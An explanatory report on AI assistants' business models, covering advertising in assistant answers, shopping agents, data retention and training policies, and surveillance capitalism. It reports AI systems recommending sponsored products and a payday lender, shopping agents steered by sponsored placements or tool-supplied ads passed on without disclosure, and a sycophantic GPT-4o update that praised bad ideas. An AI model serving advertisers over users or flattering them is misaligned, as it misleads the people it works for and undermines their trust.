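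Asking for a neutral comparison table is a simple defence, at least against overpriced flights. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment on twelve models, ten of them open models that anyone can download. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a table. For the two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero. But users have to think of asking, and most of Salvi's participants suspected nothing. A price comparison also does not protect someone who should not be taking out a loan at all. The two OpenAI models, both old, promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials.

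### When an agent does the shopping

Some AI systems, known as agents, search and buy on a person's behalf. Advertisers then have to influence the agent's choices, and they can do so without paying the company that made it.

Columbia Business School reports that shopping agents chose products less often when the shop labelled them "Sponsored", and more often when it labelled them "Overall Pick". In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma tested whether the effect of the "Sponsored" label depends on whom the agent works for. In *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues report that the label deterred agents less when their instructions said they were acting for a booking platform. An agent that avoids ads when acting for a customer may therefore avoid them less when a company that sells bookings deploys it.

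A prominent position can still change which product an agent buys. In a simulated shop described in *CAVEAT* (2026), a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 made the best purchase every time without sponsored placements, but only 63.3% of the time with them. When the shop moved a worse product into a sponsored slot, the agent's purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60. The search results showed only the price of each product's basic version. The agent had to open the product page to find the price of the version its customer wanted, and it could choose the wrong product if it relied on the shop's ranking instead.

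More reasoning might reduce this problem. In a separate study of 7,000 shopping sessions, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that a product's position affected agents' final choices mainly when the agents were set to reason less. The GPT-5.6 model in the simulated shop appears to have been on a low reasoning setting.

These ads were all artificial. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues looked for real ones in tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call outside services such as a shop's product search. They found evidence of advertising in 579 of the 101,363 servers they could examine, or 0.57%. The true number is probably higher, because many other servers required a login.

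The researchers found 6,499 ads on 226 servers. Only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. Many were links that earned the tool's operator a commission, sometimes on results that might have appeared anyway. Even when a tool labels an ad, the model receives the label as text and may leave it out of its answer. The study covered only what the tools sent to agents, so nobody yet knows how often these ads change what a user reads. But an assistant whose maker sells no advertising could still pass on an ad from a tool.

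### Can anyone check that answers are independent?

OpenAI (2026) promises that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased". It says a separate system chooses the ads, which gives some reason to believe the promise, but outsiders have no other source for how the system works. OpenAI also has a reason to keep the promise, because it would risk losing users' trust if someone exposed a hidden sponsor. In the ebook experiment, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points after they learned that the assistant had been trying to persuade them.

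Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product recommended, with the intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain hotel in 60 of every 100 answers about the Algarve. If it would have done so 60 times without advertising, advertising has had no influence. If it would have done so only 35 times, advertising has added 25 recommendations. An outsider can count the actual recommendations but can't observe how many there would have been without advertising.

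Repeated recommendations of one brand are weak evidence of advertising, because models favour some brands even when nobody pays for it. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports experiments in which models almost always chose certain familiar brands when the products were otherwise identical, but this preference disappeared when the products differed in quality.

Asking the assistant does not settle the matter either, because a model does not automatically have information about how its maker's advertising system works. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about its ads in February 2026, OpenAI said its answer was wrong, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*.

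Software can detect some advertising in an assistant's answers. Heineking and colleagues trained programs on nearly 33,000 answers, including about 10,000 into which other models had inserted ads. The best programs could locate the ads reliably even when the style changed, but simpler ones that could run on an ordinary phone or laptop performed poorly on new styles. Because such a program looks for promotional text, it would probably miss an assistant that described every rival product a little too flatly, one of the tactics most closely linked to persuasion in the ebook experiment. An assistant might also steer people with the questions it asks before recommending anything, which *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores with simulated shoppers.

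An auditor could put the same questions to ChatGPT's plans with and without ads. If both plans used the same model and the one with ads recommended advertisers more often, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's promise. Finding no difference would be less informative, because a company could train one model to favour advertisers and use it on every plan. The auditor could also track a brand's position in the answers before and after it started advertising, but companies often advertise when they have something new to sell, which might improve their position anyway. The audit described earlier found that ChatGPT's ads were clearly separate from its answers, but that does not show what the answers would have been without advertising.

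The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users cannot check for bias without access to the model's training data or to how OpenAI adjusted the model. An independent auditor who had that access, and could also see the instructions the model receives, could check for bias. Salvi and colleagues recommend such audits and suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals.

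Travel companies may need such audits more urgently than OpenAI does. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, points out that Booking, Expedia and Trip.com now offer conversational assistants that reduce a page of options to a sentence of advice, and that hotels and airlines pay them different commission rates. A travel company therefore gains directly when its assistant recommends the hotel that pays more. Liu says nobody can currently measure whether any of these assistants does so.

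## What happens to the conversations of people who pay for an AI assistant?

Paying for an AI assistant does not by itself stop the company from training its models on a person's conversations. OpenAI trains on the conversations of both free users and subscribers unless they switch this off, and Anthropic gives both groups the same choice. Both companies leave business customers' conversations out of training by default. Even when conversations are left out of training, the company may store them for a time, and its staff can sometimes read them.

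### Free users and subscribers get the same settings

According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, training is on by default for people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. Under this opt-out default, OpenAI uses their conversations for training unless they turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT's data controls. Opting out applies only to new conversations, so it doesn't exclude earlier chats.

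According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if that user has opted out of training. If someone asks 20 questions about a divorce and marks only the last answer as bad, OpenAI may train on all 20. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for training on the full environment it works in, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change it. Opting out of training also does not turn off personalised advertising, which affects Go subscribers because they see ads despite paying.

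Anthropic used to stand out among its competitors by not training on consumers' chats, as heise online's *Opt-out required* notes. But in its 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, the company asked users of its Free plan and its paid Pro and Max plans to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, with the same terms for all three plans. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they could not continue using Claude without choosing. Anthropic would keep the data for five years if they agreed, and the existing 30-day limit would still apply if they refused.

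Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, while heise online called it an opt-out. Both descriptions are fair. Everybody had to answer the question, but TechCrunch reported at the time that the training switch, in small print below a large "Accept" button, was already on, so anyone who clicked the button without reading the rest agreed to training.

Anthropic's switch does more than OpenAI promises for its own. When a user turns it off, Anthropic also stops using their older stored chats in future training, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. But it does not remove them from models it has already trained. Training on a conversation slightly changes a very large number of values inside the model, and those values also reflect everyone else's conversations, so there is no separate record to delete.

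Opting out of training has limits at Anthropic too. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse, whatever the user's setting. It also stores a conversation for up to five years if the user rates an answer in it. It does not train on incognito chats, even when the user has allowed training. It also does not train on files in connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies their contents into the chat.

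### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Other companies divide their customers in much the same way, with the main line between consumers and organisations.

**Does the company train on conversations?** (OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026; others as dated)

| Company | Free and paid consumer plans | Business plans | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the person opts out | Not by default | Not by default |
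| Anthropic | If the person allows it | Not by default | Not by default |
| Google (2025) | Yes, unless the person opts out | No | Yes for free use, no for paid use |
| Microsoft Copilot (2025) | Yes in most countries, unless the person opts out | No | No |
| GitHub Copilot (April 2026) | Yes, unless the person opts out | No | Not applicable |

In April 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began training AI on what users with individual plans for its coding assistant typed and which of the assistant's suggestions they accepted. This included people who paid for the Pro and Pro+ plans.

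In 2025, people who refused by turning off the relevant setting in Google's Gemini app also lost their saved chat history, and Google still kept their chats for up to 72 hours. With the setting on, Google kept chats for 18 months by default. Human reviewers read some of them, and Google could keep those for up to three years, even if the user had deleted the originals. Meta gave Americans no setting to turn off training on their exchanges with Meta AI, while people in the EU could file an objection.

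Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats too. The team also found that the policies often left out essential information.

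King and colleagues studied companies' written policies, which don't always match what the companies do. A reader can't tell from a vague policy whether a company's practice is careful or careless. But the study's main finding matches the companies' own help pages, and it means that a customer who dislikes the default at one large company will usually find a similar one at another.

### What a business plan changes

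OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the plans whose conversations the company doesn't use for training by default. They include ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and ChatGPT for Teachers, which OpenAI launched in 2025 as a free service for American schoolteachers. Because this default depends on the kind of contract rather than the price, it covers teachers who pay nothing but not paying Pro subscribers.

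The most likely reason is bargaining power. A bank or a hospital has lawyers who read the terms, clients' secrets to protect, and a budget large enough to be worth competing for. An individual subscriber has none of these, and the app study described earlier found that most people don't think about privacy when they compare a free version with a paid one.

A business plan protects the organisation more than the employee using it. Anthropic explains that employers on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can access and export their staff's conversation history. If an employee asks Claude at work how to handle a difficult manager, the question stays out of training, but the employer can find it.

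Organisations can also let Anthropic train on their sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, by joining the scheme described in Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*. Ratings are an exception here too, because the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the company to train on chats that a customer reports through the feedback button.

### How long companies keep conversations, and who can read them

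A company may still keep a person's conversations after they refuse to let it train on them. OpenAI never trains on temporary chats, for example, but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When someone deletes an ordinary chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the person's account or must keep it for security or legal reasons.

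Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same 30 days for deleted chats. If the company's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic can keep the chat for two years and the scores those systems gave it for seven.

Authorized staff and contractors at OpenAI may read conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user who has asked for support, handle legal matters, or improve the model. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. OpenAI advises people not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for someone who wants help understanding a diagnosis.

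API customers get shorter storage, and some can get none. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. An organisation can apply for zero data retention, which keeps its content out of those logs if OpenAI approves the request. Even then, OpenAI keeps any image that its software identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, and some API features still store data.

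From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts and answers for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, even if those customers had zero data retention arrangements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, for example when somebody sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one will work. A company that deletes each request immediately cannot see the pattern. Anthropic said its employees could read the stored conversations only if its systems flagged them for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing.

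Less than three months later, Anthropic announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The company said it had worked on the system with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, health care and law. Until the system was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention back on two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for API customers.

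The June rule did not affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept conversations on those plans for safety purposes. Nobody has offered Claude Pro subscribers storage that they control themselves.

### From a conversation to a change in the model

Companies do not publish their full training methods, but the general procedure is well known from research. Suppose a subscriber asks an assistant whether to put their savings into a mail-order candle business. The assistant praises the idea, and the subscriber clicks thumbs up.

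The company stores the conversation with its rating. It then selects conversations its rules allow it to use and tries to reduce the personal information in them. OpenAI says it takes steps to do this but does not promise to remove all of that information.

The company can then use a conversation to train the model in two ways. It can adjust the model to make it more likely to produce the words of a good answer after the same question. Or it can use the rating to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts how much people will like an answer. In the next step, called reinforcement learning, the main model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

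Some feedback compares two answers instead of rating one. ChatGPT, for example, has sometimes shown people two answers and asked which they prefer. A common formula turns the reward model's scores for answers A and B into a prediction:

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. When someone chooses B, training moves the two scores slightly closer together. After many thousands of choices, the scores reflect what users tend to prefer, and the company can apply them to questions nobody has asked before.

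Users don't always prefer what is good for them, so a company usually combines several signals, and the result depends on how much weight each one gets. In the candle case, one signal could measure the quality of the advice and another could be the predicted share of thumbs up.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of advice | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Predicted share of thumbs up | 0.60 | 0.90 |
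| Combined score, ratings count for 20% | **0.76** | 0.66 |
| Combined score, ratings count for 50% | 0.70 | **0.75** |

With these numbers, training favours the honest answer when ratings count for less than 40% of the score and the flattering answer when they count for more. This shift happens even though the answers stay the same and no one at the company has decided that the assistant should flatter people.

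On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, praising bad ideas and agreeing with people when it should have corrected them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

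The ratings are a probable but unproven cause, because OpenAI did not measure how much of the problem came from them alone. Advertisers were not involved. OpenAI was using people's feedback to improve the service for them, but made it worse for both free users and subscribers, including those who had opted out of training.

### How much do conversations improve a model?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that sharing conversations leads to better models. Anthropic mentions improvements in coding, analysis and reasoning, and in detecting harmful content. Neither company's explanations to users include a figure for the improvement.

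*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI experiment that used requests customers had sent through the API. Paid contractors wrote good answers to some of the requests and ranked the model's answers to others. After this training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable values) gave answers that people preferred to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

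That is a large gain from tens of thousands of requests. The customers supplied realistic questions, but most of the effort came from the contractors. The experiment does not show how much a company would learn from ordinary chats without paying people to judge them.

A more direct result comes from the coding tool Cursor, whose Tab feature suggests the next piece of code for the programmer to accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) reports that a new version trained on these choices made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but saw fewer that they didn't use.

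Usage data probably helps most where people's behaviour shows whether the answer worked. When a programmer accepts a line of code, the signal is unusually clear, because they generally want to use it. A thumbs up for advice about candles may mean only that the advice was pleasant to read.

Anthropic's history suggests that consumers' chats are useful but not essential. It built several generations of competitive models before it began training on these chats in 2025, and it still excludes most data from business customers, who supply much of its revenue. But it probably would not have risked annoying its subscribers if it thought their chats had no value for training.

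### What companies offer for data

Since December 2024, OpenAI has given some API customers free use of its models if they share their traffic, according to its *Good News! Extended*. This comes close to putting a price on conversations, although OpenAI doesn't make the same offer to ChatGPT users. API sharing is off by default, and the owner of the customer's organisation has to switch it on.

AI companies charge API customers by the token, a word or piece of a word. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* sets the allowance at up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Customers in the two lowest usage tiers get a quarter of that. The implied payment is the allowance multiplied by the September 2026 list prices in OpenAI's *Pricing*.

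| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Free tokens a day | 1 million | 10 million |
| List price per million tokens the customer sends | $5 | $2 |
| List price per million tokens the model writes | $30 | $12 |
| Daily value if the customer sends nearly all the tokens | $5 | $20 |
| Daily value if the customer sends 80% of them | $10 | $40 |
| Daily value if the model writes nearly all of them | $30 | $120 |

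A customer who used up both allowances every day, sending 80% of the tokens, would get $50 worth of service a day, or $1,500 over 30 days. That would take a great deal of text, because an exchange of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, would earn the customer two cents on GPT-5.5.

Heavy users save less for each token they share. Suppose a customer shares 10 million tokens of GPT-5.5 traffic in a day, which would normally cost $100. Only the first million is free, so the customer saves $10 but OpenAI receives all 10 million. That is a saving of $1 per million tokens shared, compared with $10 for a customer who shares only the free million. The heavy user could avoid this by sharing only one project and keeping the rest private.

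These values are an upper limit on what the offer costs OpenAI. OpenAI loses that much revenue only if the customer would otherwise have bought the same tokens at full price. If not, it loses only the cost of the computing, which is presumably below the list price. Many customers also normally pay less than the list price. For example, OpenAI charges half as much for work that can wait and a tenth as much for text that GPT-5.5 has recently processed.

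The data could be worth more or less to OpenAI than the free allowance costs. Some of what looks like payment for data is ordinary marketing, because a free allowance also attracts developers who may build a product on OpenAI's models and later become large customers.

Another of its offers separates the two somewhat better. OpenAI lets some customers train their own version of o4-mini, a small model. Using the trained model costs $4 per million tokens sent and $16 per million tokens written, or half as much if the customer shares the data from that training. Only the data sharing differs between the two prices. However, OpenAI is closing this service, and the discount applies to specialised training data, which may be worth more than ordinary chats.

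The free tokens may not go to the people who wrote the conversations. If a homework app shares its traffic, for example, the tokens go to the app's owner and not to the students. OpenAI requires the organisation to confirm that it has the necessary permissions, but the students still depend on the app's owner to ask them.

Among the large AI companies, Google's API is the clearest case of a free service that takes data and a paid one that does not. Under its 2025 terms, developers could use some Gemini models free, but Google could use what they sent to improve its products and let people review it. Google did not use paying developers' data to improve its products. The law mattered as much as the price, though, because Google applied the paid terms to free use by developers in the EU, Switzerland and Britain.

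ChatGPT's ordinary users pay the same whether or not they allow OpenAI to train on their conversations. OpenAI offers API customers free tokens for sharing their data, which they don't do by default. Consumers share theirs unless they opt out, so OpenAI has no reason to pay them for it.

### Memories and court orders

Opting out of having chats used for training does not stop an assistant from saving information about its user. ChatGPT can save memories, which are short statements about a person that it uses in later chats. The controls for memories are in a different part of the settings from the training switch.

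In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Abhisek Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological details. The 80 volunteers are a small group and may not be typical, but the result suggests that ChatGPT creates most people's memories unprompted, and that they would have to read the list to know what is in it.

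These notes spare the user from explaining the same allergy twice. They also gather scattered remarks into a short file, which is more useful than months of chats to anyone who gets into the account.

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. The order covered Free, Plus and Pro users, as well as API customers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

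OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025. Later that year the court ordered the company to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users were not parties to the case, and most had no way of knowing whether the sample included their chats.

Pro subscribers had no more protection from this order than free users. Organisations with zero data retention had more protection because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve.

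### A scientific dispute and a bankruptcy

Scientists have a particular reason to worry about where their conversations go, because an unpublished result loses much of its value if someone else announces it first. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

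Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. Independent discovery is also plausible, because different groups can find the same thing by searching the same DNA databases.

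No public evidence shows that Anthropic's biologists read the team's conversations or that its model was trained on them. The case still exposes a weakness in every promise described here, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data or the access logs. A customer who suspects a leak can only ask the company that would be responsible for it.

A company's promises also depend on it staying in business. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It offered both a free service and a paid subscription. Many people had told its characters things they would not tell a friend. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot.

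In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would continue and that users' data would go with it, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not sell users' data, Anthropic most recently in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Such a promise would not necessarily prevent a transfer like Character.AI's. California's privacy law defines "sell" broadly, but it does not count a transfer of personal information in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale, provided the new owner keeps to the law's limits on how it uses the data.

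## Does surveillance capitalism describe AI assistants?

Surveillance capitalism describes AI assistants well when companies use conversations to choose ads, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT and Meta does with Meta AI. It describes the rest of the business less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by charging for answers. Using subscribers' conversations to help train the next model is harder to classify, because whether it counts as surveillance capitalism depends almost entirely on the definition.

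### The case for applying the theory

Zuboff published her book before ChatGPT existed, but she thinks her theory also covers later AI development. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls AI development the latest phase of surveillance capitalism and says Zuboff restated that view in 2025. El Louadi also argues that investors value AI companies so highly because they expect exclusive access to the behavioural data of billions of people.

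Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) argue in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* that because larger models need more training data, competing companies will gather as much as they can and pay as little as possible for it. Once people cannot do their jobs without an assistant, they are "over a barrel", and the company can press them for more data. In the paper's hypothetical example, someone asks a chatbot to help design a house, and the chatbot also finds a builder and handles the payments. The company behind it can then deny future work to a builder who misses a deadline, or cut off a customer who pays late, much like the lender in Zuboff's book who switches off a car's engine.

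They thought it "almost inevitable" that people would have to hand over personal data to use generative AI. So far this has only partly happened. In 2025 Meta gave Americans no way to opt out of having their data used for training, but OpenAI and Anthropic let people opt out and keep using the service. The argument about training data is also incomplete, because models learn mostly from text that people published for other readers, and Anthropic long trained its models without consumers' chats. A language model predicts the next word of a text, whereas Zuboff's prediction products forecast what a person will do.

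Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, argue that chatbots collect better data than a search box because they seem human. People confide in something that feels like a friend, and as they come to depend on it, they talk to it more often and about more of their lives. They also think about the chatbot's character rather than the company behind it, and may resist rules that would change that character. When the companion app Replika removed explicit content in 2023, some users compared the change to a lobotomy.

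Replika is an awkward example of surveillance capitalism because it sells subscriptions. A company can profit from a lonely customer's dependence by collecting the monthly fee, without selling a prediction to anyone. Olof-Ors and Smit also have no measurements of their own, and they say it is too early to assess reliably how AI affects people's thinking. Their point about confiding has held up better, since Meta began using people's chats to choose ads a month after the paper appeared.

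Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argues that AI grew out of the surveillance business. Modern AI needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, and the companies that already had these built them up largely to sell advertising. History partly supports her, since Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's assistants, in 2017. But a technology's origins don't determine how companies make money from it now. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and did not sell ads until 2026.

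Whittaker is also concerned about power. El Louadi quotes her as describing "the greatest concentration of computational and economic power in history", in the hands of three or four companies. This concern is serious, but it would apply equally to companies that had never sold predictions about people.

### Where the money comes from

Consumer subscriptions supplied about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in October 2024, according to Gulf News. Consumers still supplied about 60% at the start of 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that businesses supplied more than half of the company's roughly $10 billion in third-quarter revenue.

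Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company's total run rate in September was about $50 billion, after it lowered an earlier figure by $20 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). The $3 billion run rate for ads in December is 6% of that, and the true share is probably lower because total revenue has been growing.

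Anthropic sells no ads and gets about 80% of its business from companies, according to Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. These figures count against El Louadi's explanation of what investors are paying for. Business customers now supply most of the revenue at both companies, and neither trains on those customers' conversations by default.

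AI assistants also differ from Google's early search engine in the cost of each answer. In Zuboff's history, every extra search gave Google more data at very little cost. Each answer from an assistant, however, uses expensive computing time. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI tracks a "compute margin", the share of revenue left after paying to run its models for paying users.

By a rough calculation, ads pay for little computing per user. ChatGPT's ads earn about 21 cents per user per month, based on the 1.2 billion weekly users that Sacra reports for November. At September's list price of $12 per million tokens, that would buy about 13,000 words of output from GPT-5.6 Terra, or 430 words a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list price, so 21 cents would cover more words than this, but a heavy user could still cost more than their ads bring in.

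Kuhn's point about flat monthly fees is stronger for an AI assistant, because an extra hour of chat adds to the company's costs but not to its revenue. The company's incentive is different with API customers, who pay by the token and so bring in more revenue when they use more.

The share of revenue that a practice brings in is evidence of a company's incentives, but it doesn't measure how many people the practice affects. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so a line of business that supplies 6% of revenue can still involve the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. A company's dependence on business customers also doesn't protect its other users.

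### A subscriber whose chats train the model

Suppose a teacher pays $20 a month for an assistant and uses it to plan the school timetable. The assistant keeps putting two classes in the same room, and the teacher corrects it until the timetable works. The company uses the conversation to train its next model, then sells access to that model to a firm that makes timetable software.

On a strict reading of the theory, this isn't surveillance capitalism. In The Intercept's summary, Zuboff sees the real product as predictions about people's futures, sold to the highest bidder. Nobody has bought a prediction about the teacher. The company used the corrections to improve the service, and the teacher will get the better version too. Zuboff approved when Google used misspelled searches in the same way, which she called the reinvestment cycle.

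The company may well have predicted something about its users, since reward models predict which answers people will like. But it uses those predictions to change its own product. On the strict reading of surveillance capitalism, the predictions would have to help the company sell something to an outsider, such as an advertiser.

On a broad reading, the company has taken something valuable from the teacher without paying for it. In an interview with Olaf Bruns for The Progressive Post, a European political magazine, Zuboff said capitalism evolves by taking things that exist outside the market and bringing them into it. A teacher's corrections fit that description because they began as part of a private task and ended up in a product the company sells to others.

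OpenAI gives free tokens to API customers who share their data, which suggests what a subscriber's data might be worth. At the rate worked out earlier, about two cents for a 2,000-token exchange on GPT-5.5, a subscriber who had 200 such exchanges a month would be giving away $4 worth of data, a fifth of the $20 subscription. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from list prices and from API customers rather than subscribers, but it is enough to make "uncompensated" a reasonable complaint.

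| Practice | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Past chats help choose an ad | Yes | Yes |
| A subscriber's chats train a model that the company sells to others | No | Yes |
| Text from public websites trains the model | No | Yes |
| The assistant remembers an allergy so that it can suggest safe recipes | No | Yes, if every "personalised" service counts |
| A bank's chats stay out of training | No | No |

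The condition in the fourth row comes from the same interview, in which Zuboff said that every service with "personalised" in its name takes part in surveillance capitalism's supply chains. Taken literally, her statement would include an assistant that remembers an allergy only to help the person who has it.

On the strict reading, the theory covers at most about 6% of OpenAI's revenue and none of Anthropic's. The broad reading covers nearly all the revenue of both, because even a bank that keeps its own chats private is paying for a model trained on other people's writing.

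The strict reading is more useful because it explains why a company would want to know more about a particular person and then steer them, which is the part of Zuboff's theory that made it alarming. The broad reading cannot explain this, because the company has no need to know who the teacher is or what the teacher will do next. Under the broad reading, the early spelling checker would also count as surveillance capitalism, though Zuboff herself treats it as harmless. The teacher's complaint is about consent and payment, and it can be valid without the theory.

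The strict reading is hard to apply to a free ChatGPT account, where the same chat can both train the model and help choose an ad. As Lucas objected, the two readings distinguish between uses of data rather than kinds of data.

### What happens when a company sells both ads and subscriptions

Zuboff's theory has little to say about companies that sell both subscriptions and ads. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, built an economic model of one. A single company with no rivals offers a menu of plans, each with a level of capability *q*, an amount of advertising *α* between 0 and 1, and a price *T*. Customers differ only in *θ*, the value they place on capability. The company knows how these values are spread across the population, but not what any particular customer's value is. A customer's gain from a plan is:

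θ · q · (1 − δα) − T

The term *δ* is the share of the assistant's usefulness that customers lose at full advertising. They might lose it because a sponsor distorts the advice, or because they hold back details that they don't want the company to use for ads. Capability costs the company *q*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. Its advertising revenue from each customer is:

λqα + r(α − α²/2)

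The part with *r* is the ad revenue that doesn't depend on how good the assistant is. The part with *λ* grows with capability, on the assumption that a better assistant learns more about what a person wants and can target ads more closely.

The table uses one of Ji and colleagues' numerical examples (*δ* = 0.6, *λ* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15). The dollar amounts assume that full capability is worth $100 a month to the customer who values it most. The percentages are the capability that customers benefit from after the loss from ads.

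| Value the customer puts on full capability | Most profitable plan without ads | Most profitable plan with ads allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Nothing useful | Nothing useful |
| $50 | Nothing useful | 8% for $3.00, with full advertising |
| $75 | 50% for $31.25 | 24.5% for $14.08, with some advertising |
| $100 | 100% for $75.00 | 100% for $78.75, with no advertising |

Without ads, the company offers nothing to the $50 customer. It could sell that customer a cheap plan, but better-paying customers would be tempted to switch to it, and the company would have to cut their prices to keep them. Ads bring in enough money to make the cheap plan worthwhile. The $50 customer gains $1 by paying $3 for something worth $4.

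The $75 customer pays much less than before but also gets much less, and their gain falls from $6.25 to $4.29. The $100 customer never sees an ad but pays $3.75 more for the same service, because the alternatives have got worse. Without ads, this customer could have gained $18.75 from the middle plan. With ads, they would gain only about $10.42 from it, so the company can charge more for the top plan before they would switch.

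In this model, advertising gives some people access to an assistant but leaves others worse off, including subscribers who pay to avoid ads. Ads could therefore widen access, as OpenAI claims, and still make things worse for paying customers, as critics complain.

In the model, limits on advertising can help or hurt customers. In an example where ads do more damage, customers gain an average of $3.16 each (on the same dollar scale) with no limit, $4.17 under a complete ban and $4.90 if the law caps ads at 78% of the maximum. But where some people get nothing useful, as in the table, a slight limit reduces customers' total gain because the company stops serving some of the people whose service ads had paid for.

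Ji and colleagues also predict that if computing became cheaper, the company would give better answers and show the same number of ads or fewer. Its advertising revenue could still rise, because each ad would appear in a more informative conversation. In one of their examples, halving the cost of capability raises advertising revenue by about 3.6%.

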